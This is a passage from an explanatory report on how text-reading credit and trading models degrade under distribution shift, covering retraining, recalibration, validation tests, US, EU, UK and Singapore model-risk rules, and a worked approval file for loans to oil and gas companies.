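Finding the right passages was the main difficulty. An ordinary search compares vectors, and two sentences that give a company's revenue for 2021 and for 2022 have nearly the same vector. In the time-aware version, an LLM extracts facts with their dates, works out which dates the question concerns, and filters out facts from other times. Adding the 2024 calls lowered the ordinary search's accuracy on older questions from 38.5% to 36.6%, probably because there were more passages that looked alike. GPT-4o-mini helped write the questions and judged the answers, so the differences between methods are more reliable than the percentages.

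Retrieval can supply facts from after a model's training cutoff, including new names and events, which helps with covariate shift. It doesn't change how the bank converts those facts into a probability of default. If a fully drawn credit line is no longer a bad sign, the model will still be misled when it retrieves the latest file and finds one mentioned there.

### Further pretraining on recent or financial text

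Further pretraining continues a language model's original training in predicting tokens, using text from a new period or field. A lender can do it straight away because it needs no data on loan outcomes. In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, Ponnock (2025) trained two small Llama models this way on 400 million tokens of American company filings. The models' loss on filings fell, mostly during the first 200 million tokens, while their loss on general text barely changed.

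But predicting the next word of a filing better doesn't necessarily help with investment decisions. In trading simulations by He and colleagues, FinBERT, which was pretrained on financial text, had a Sharpe ratio of 3.86, compared with 4.18 for the general BERT model. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the result gives no sign that financial pretraining helped. Recent text also made little difference to general language ability. Yearly pretraining from 1999 to 2024 raised ChronoBERT's score on a standard set of language tests only from 84.7 to 85.5.

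Specialising a model can also weaken its other abilities. Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, report that merging a finance-trained version of Llama 3 with the original recovered general knowledge that the extra training had cost it. The simplest kind of merging moves each weight part of the way back:

θ = θ₀ + λ(θ_f − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the original weight, θ_f is the weight after financial training, and λ is between 0.1 and 0.9. Over 18 financial tasks, the merged model did slightly better on average than whichever of the two models was better at each task. The researchers chose λ by its benchmark score, so the advantage may be smaller on new tasks.

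Further pretraining can reduce the harm from covariate shift by teaching the model words such as "COVID-19". It can't repair label shift or concept shift, because raw text doesn't show how many borrowers default or which ones.

### Adapting to a new industry or document

A bank that starts lending to shipping companies could train a separate shipping model or add the new loans to its general one. Cheung (2026) made a similar comparison in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, using share prices instead of text. Cheung fine-tuned TimesFM, a forecasting model, once on shares from all sectors and once for each of eleven sectors. On held-out S&P 500 shares, the general version correctly predicted the direction of the price over 128 trading days 64.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the sector versions. The sector versions probably did worse because each had much less training data. But always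 predicting a rise would have been right 65.8% of the time, so the study shows that splitting the data lowered accuracy, not that the general version had any skill.

A compromise is to train one model on all industries and adjust its output for each:

log odds of default = f(x) + b_k

where f(x) is the general model's score for text x and b_k is the adjustment for industry k. With few defaults, the bank should keep the adjustment small. Suppose 4% of all its borrowers default, but only 6 of its first 300 shipping borrowers (2%) do. If it treats its general experience as worth another 300 loans, it estimates the shipping rate as (6 + 12)/600, or 3%, and sets b_k so that its average prediction for shipping companies is 3%. After 3,000 shipping loans and 60 defaults, the same method gives 2.2%.

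This adjustment corrects for a different default rate, but not for changes in what words mean. To handle a toy shop that draws on its credit line every October, the model would need a separate weight for the sentence about the credit line, and the bank would need many more loan outcomes to estimate that weight.

Another option is to ask different questions in each industry. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) fits a separate model in each sector to scores from a questionnaire about analysts' outlooks. In consumer staples, AUROC was 0.580 for upward revisions and 0.631 for downward ones, but performance was weaker for financial and real estate companies. The paper suggests adding questions about credit quality for banks and occupancy for property companies. These might help, but the differences in performance between sectors don't alone show that missing questions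 are the cause.

Adapting to a new type of document raises similar problems. In *What Transfers Under Source Shift?*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to sort climate disclosures into four categories. They adapted the models with passages from company reports, then tested them on other report passages and on a collection of shorter example disclosures. The table shows the average gain in F1 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, over unadapted models of the same kind.

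| Adaptation | Company reports | Example disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Similar labelled passages in the prompt | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Random labelled passages in the prompt | 2.9 | 2.3 |

Written definitions of the categories transferred best, and they improved results more on the example disclosures than on the reports. Similar passages lost nearly all their advantage, probably because similar wording predicts the right category less well when the documents differ.

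Even a little labelled text from the target source can help. Definitions written from 80 labelled report passages raised the average F1 of four models on reports to 63.8, from 56.3 with official definitions of the same length. On the example disclosures, the new definitions lowered F1 from 66.3 to 63.8. A bank could label 80 documents from a new industry within days and write definitions from them. This would help a model classify what the documents say, but the bank would still have to wait to learn which statements predict default in that industry.

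### Choosing a response to an alarm

After ruling out a broken data feed or a vendor's change to the model, a bank has four main options.

| What the bank finds | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking holds, but defaults are too high or too low in every risk group | Label shift | Recalibrate the probabilities |
| The ranking is worse in one industry or type of document | Unfamiliar text or local concept shift | Stop using the model there and collect outcomes |
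| The ranking is worse everywhere and has stayed worse | Lasting concept shift | Retrain, then test on later loans |
| The text no longer improves on the model without it, or there are too few outcomes to tell | Unknown | Withdraw the text score |

Recalibrating with the base-rate formula given earlier is the quickest repair and needs only an estimate of the new default rate. A bank can also limit the model to borrowers for whom it still works, but must then have another way to assess the rest. A lender may lose little predictive power by withdrawing the text score, as at the South American lender, where loan notes added nothing to the credit variables. A fund that trades only on text has no other signals to fall back on, so it may prefer to reduce its positions while it investigates.

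Retraining is risky when the new data come from a brief crisis. Suppose the invented bank's concept shift lasts six months, during which only 2% of companies with the credit-line sentence default, instead of the usual 20%. A default costs the bank nineteen times what it earns on a repaid loan. If the bank keeps its old model during the crisis and refuses 100 such companies, it misses a profit equal to the earnings on 60 repaid loans (98 − 2 × 19). If it retrains on the crisis data and lends to 100 such companies after the default rate returns to 20%, it loses as much as it would earn on 300 repaid loans (80 − 20 × 19). Lending to these companies therefore pays off only if the bank is at least 83% sure that the crisis pattern will last.

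The wait for outcomes makes this mistake more likely. If a crisis ran from March to August 2020, an 18-month window for defaults on the last of those loans would end in February 2022. A bank that retrained in March 2022 on only the latest loans with complete outcomes would be fitting its model to a crisis that had ended a year and a half earlier. The bank could instead train on crisis and normal periods together. With nine normal half-years and one crisis half-year of equal size, the default rate for companies with the sentence would be 18.2%, so the model would still treat the sentence as a warning. But if the new pattern were permanent, this model would be slow to learn it. Running the old and new models side by side on new loans would help the bank find out which pattern holds.

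If the old model led the bank to refuse every company that used the sentence, retraining also can't reveal that the sentence has become harmless, unless the bank approved a few such companies as a test.

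## What must be shown before use, and what rules require

Rules in the US, the EU and the UK call for testing and monitoring of text models used in lending, but they don't set a minimum accuracy, so a bank mostly has to decide for itself how good a model must be. American regulators' guidance covers a fine-tuned classifier that turns loan notes into default probabilities, but not an LLM prompted to do the same. Much of what a bank should check before use therefore comes from the research.

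### The US guidance of April 2026

From 2011, American banks managed their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

SR 26-2 deals with distribution shift without using the term. The regulators say that banks generally validate a model before first using it, and they include out-of-time tests among the validation tests they mention. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if the bank limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its output with real outcomes and checks whether changes in products, clients or market conditions have made it less reliable.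 If the results fall outside limits the bank has set, it considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

A bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider extra analysis of the new use and review its existing controls. The same principles apply to vendor models. A vendor may keep its code and data secret, but the bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep checking its results against outcomes.

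This advice is sensible, but a bank could follow it without testing a model on a later period. The guidance lists out-of-time testing as one of several possible tests. Another is out-of-sample testing, which includes random splits, and a random split made one news model look three times as good as a chronological test did. The regulators don't mention held-out industries, near-copies of the same text or a comparison with a model that uses no text. They advise banks to test more thoroughly when a model affects a larger portfolio or more important decisions, but they give no figures.

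The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words this slightly differently, ruling out criticism for non-compliance "alone". Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

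Many small-business lenders fall below the $30 billion threshold. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The OCC has withdrawn its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

### Classifiers inside the guidance, prompted LLMs outside it

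SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that draws on statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates from data. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that this is narrower than the 2011 definition. A BERT classifier that reads a loan officer's note and gives a 12% chance of default easily fits the new definition. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (which can take actions on its own) as "novel and rapidly evolving", but applies the principles to other AI.

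Suppose one bank uses that classifier and another gives the same note to an LLM, which also outputs 12%. Both banks refuse loans when the estimate is above 10%. The applicants, the amounts at stake and the decisions are identical, but the guidance covers only the first bank's model. Yet the LLM has problems that the classifier lacks. Its vendor may change it without notice, and its training text may include what later happened to the borrower's industry.

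Mixed systems are harder to classify. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite loan notes and then trained BERT on the results. Only the BERT part of that system would be in scope and need validation, but ChatGPT's rewriting changed the meaning of words such as "repay". The regulators count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk, so a careful validator would probably examine ChatGPT's output too. It is less clear how to treat an LLM that only supplies vectors to a regression and never generates text, because the guidance doesn't define generative AI.

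Banks should still have controls for LLMs even though the guidance leaves them out. According to the footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance.

Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defends the exclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*. She argues that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose, that new technology may need a different approach, and that other governance practices can support its adoption. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* gives a more practical reason, which is that a bank can't fully validate a model before use if the vendor keeps updating it and staff keep finding new uses for it.

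That is a good argument against relying on a single validation. But it is no reason for the comparison of scores with later defaults to depend on the type of model. A bank has more reason to monitor a model that changes often, and the monitoring advice in SR 26-2 would work just as well for an LLM's scores.

Critics mostly object that the exclusion left a gap. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that applying the old framework rigidly to LLMs was slowing careful adoption, but objects that the regulators removed it without a replacement. It argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its LLMs, and that the bank will have no agreed standard to cite. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that a group of attorneys general has urged Congress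 to move in the opposite direction from the regulators.

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November 2026, when it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the US government's new term for AI. The OCC states that the April principles apply to non-generative models and that the new framework is more applicable to generative and agentic ones. It lists credit decisions among the uses. Examiners can consider whether a bank has documented what the system may do, who is accountable for it, and how the bank would suspend it. The OCC also suggests monitoring for rare but harmful failures as well as average performance.

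The OCC also suggests classifying risk by the consequences of a failure, not by how sophisticated the technology is. On that principle, the two banks in the example would face similar scrutiny. However, the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It is also meant for the OCC's own examiners, so it does not directly affect banks that the Federal Reserve or the FDIC supervises.

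A fuller answer on what the rules require may take a while. In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the three regulators would ask "in the near future" for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 2 December, contains no such request, so the regulators have probably not made one. The list does include proposed guidance on managing outside suppliers, which could affect banks that rent an LLM from a vendor. The regulators extended its comment period in November.

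### Rules in the EU, the UK and Singapore, and for trading

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems by their use. Annex III lists as high-risk any system that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness or gives them a credit score, except systems for detecting fraud. A bank that prompts an LLM to assess a personal loan therefore has the same duties as one that uses a classifier. This category does not include loans to companies, so a model that reads corporate filings would not be high-risk on this ground.

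Several of the duties concern changing performance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the developer must state that level in the instructions for use. Article 10 requires training and testing data to reflect the setting in which people will use the system, including its geography. This requirement directly affects a lender that moves a model to a new region. Article 72 requires the developer to keep collecting and analysing performance data after release, and Article 26 requires the user to monitor the system and suspend it if it presents certain risks. A bank that builds its own model can have the duties of both developer and user, although it can meet some of them through existing banking rules on internal governance.

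An amendment postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, a bank will have to work out what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for its loans.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. The statement resembles the old American guidance. Under it, the regulator expects banks to check whether changes in clients or markets call for recalibration or a new model. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs and makes no exception for generative AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore described how banks monitor AI models for drift in an information paper in December 2024. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines for all financial institutions, covering both monitoring and generative AI.

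Under EU rules from 2017, investment firms must test their trading algorithms before use and after substantial changes, make sure that they keep working in stressed markets, and review them every year. Firms must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. These rules protect the market from faulty orders but don't require the forecasts behind the orders to be accurate, so a firm could comply while trading on a sentiment score that no longer predicts returns.

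### An approval file for energy companies

Suppose an American bank with $60 billion in assets uses a BERT classifier to read annual reports from the retailers it lends to. When the classifier warns about a company, a credit officer reviews it. The bank now wants the same warnings for its 400 oil and gas borrowers. About 12 of them (3%) fall 90 days behind on a payment in the year after their report.

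The retail model could easily misread oil and gas companies' reports. A retailer that mentions falling oil prices is usually reporting cheaper deliveries, while an oil producer is reporting lower income. "Reserves" may mean cash in a retailer's report and oil in the ground in a producer's. But the bank has lent to oil and gas companies for years, so it can test the model on old reports with known outcomes.

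The table shows what the bank's approval file might contain. "Rules" means SR 26-2, which recommends these steps but doesn't require them. All the figures are invented, and another bank would need its own.

| Part of the file | What it requires | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Annual reports of oil and gas companies; a warning leads only to a review | Rules |
| Out-of-time test | Train on reports up to 2021, test on 2023–2025 | Rules suggest the test; research adds the one-year gap |
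| New-industry test | Compare the retail model with one that has also trained on energy reports | Rules suggest extra analysis; research supplies the design |
| Minimum result | At least 11 defaults among 120 warnings, and more than credit data alone would find | Rules leave limits to the bank; research supplies the comparison |
| Bad-year test | At least 7 defaults among 40 warnings in 2020 | Research |
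| Trial | Score one year's reports without showing officers the results | Research |
| Alarm limits | More than 19 warnings per 100 reports, or more than 16 defaults a year without a warning | Rules suggest limits; research supplies the method |
| Owner | A named person in credit risk, with a separate validator | Rules |
| Fallback | Choose companies for review using credit data alone | Rules suggest a plan; research supplies the baseline |

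The bank excludes the 30 wind and solar developers it lends to from the scope because only one has ever defaulted, which is too few for any test. It also rules out using the warnings to refuse credit or set interest rates. Either would be a new use that needs its own analysis, since a wrong warning would then cost the borrower money instead of wasting some of an officer's time.

**Minimum results.** The test covers 1,200 reports with 36 defaults, and the model flags the riskiest tenth, or 120 reports, for review. Each review costs $5,000, and spotting a future default early saves the bank an average of $100,000, so reviews cover their cost if at least one warning in 20 is correct, or 6 out of 120. The file sets the minimum at 11 correct warnings, the smallest number for which a 95% confidence interval lies entirely above one in 20. This calculation treats the reports as independent, so the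 bank should also check the interval by resampling whole companies.

Suppose the retail model finds 7 of the 36 defaults. Choosing the same number of companies by their ordinary credit data finds 9, so the retail model fails, even though 7 is above the break-even point. A version that has also trained on older energy reports finds 13 and passes. The bank has changed the model, so it has to validate the new version and can't just call it an extension of the retail model. It also can't be sure that the text helps, because the new version finds only four more defaults than the credit data, which could easily be luck.

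Data from 2023 to 2025 provide little evidence of how the model would perform in an oil price collapse, so the file includes a separate test on 2020, when 30 of the 400 companies defaulted. For this test, the bank trains a version of the model on reports up to 2018, which leaves time for their outcomes to become known. A random selection of 40 companies would include about three of the defaults on average, and seven or more less than 3% of the time.

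During the 2027 trial, the model scores every oil and gas report as it arrives, but the bank stores the scores where credit officers can't see them. If officers acted on a warning, they might cut a company's credit line and cause a default, or renegotiate the loan and prevent one, so the outcome would no longer show whether the warning had been right. The bank also records which companies the officers were already worried about, because a warning about a problem they already know of is not worth another $5,000.

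The last outcomes arrive at the end of 2028, so the trial takes two years. Even then it can only catch a serious failure. If the model finds defaults as often as it did in the test, it should give warnings for about 4 of the 12 companies that default. Under the rule in the file, the project stops if the model finds fewer than two. A model as good as the test suggested would fail this check about 4% of the time, and a useless model that picked companies at random would still pass about a third of the time. The trial therefore supplements the tests on old reports but can't replace them. It is better at revealing practical faults, such as scanned reports that the software can't read.

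The bank's first alarm counts the model's warnings. About 100 reports arrive each quarter, and 10 should lead to a warning. More than 19 would be very unlikely by chance if nothing had changed, so the alarm goes off above that number. Someone should then read the reports rather than switch the model off, because 25 warnings might be right if oil prices have just halved. The second alarm counts defaults among companies that received no warning. The bank expects about eight a year, and more than 16 would suggest that the model is missing a new kind of trouble. This alarm is slow, so the bank also tracks missed payments and a drift statistic, whose threshold it has simulated for batches of 100 reports.

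**Owner and fallback.** *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could name the one person accountable for an AI system without making a phone call. The file names a manager in the credit risk department rather than the head of energy lending, whose pay depends on loan volume and who therefore has a reason to ignore warnings. SR 26-2 mentions this kind of conflict of interest. A separate validator, who did not help build the model, has the authority to stop its use.

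If the validator stops the model, officers go back to choosing 40 companies a year by their credit data. In the test, they would have missed four more defaults over three years this way, at a cost of about $133,000 a year. Reviewing all 400 companies instead of 40 would cost an extra $1.8 million a year. Because going back to credit data costs so little, the validator can stop the model whenever an alarm has no clear explanation.

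If the bank used a prompted LLM instead, SR 26-2 would not apply, and an OCC examiner might turn to the November framework if this were a national bank. The bank would also need to record the model's version and rescore a fixed set of old reports to detect changes by the vendor. More seriously, it could not rely on the test from 2023 to 2025 if the LLM's training text covered those years. The main evidence would then be a trial with about 12 defaults. SR 26-2 therefore excludes the kind of model for which a bank is likely to have the least evidence before use.
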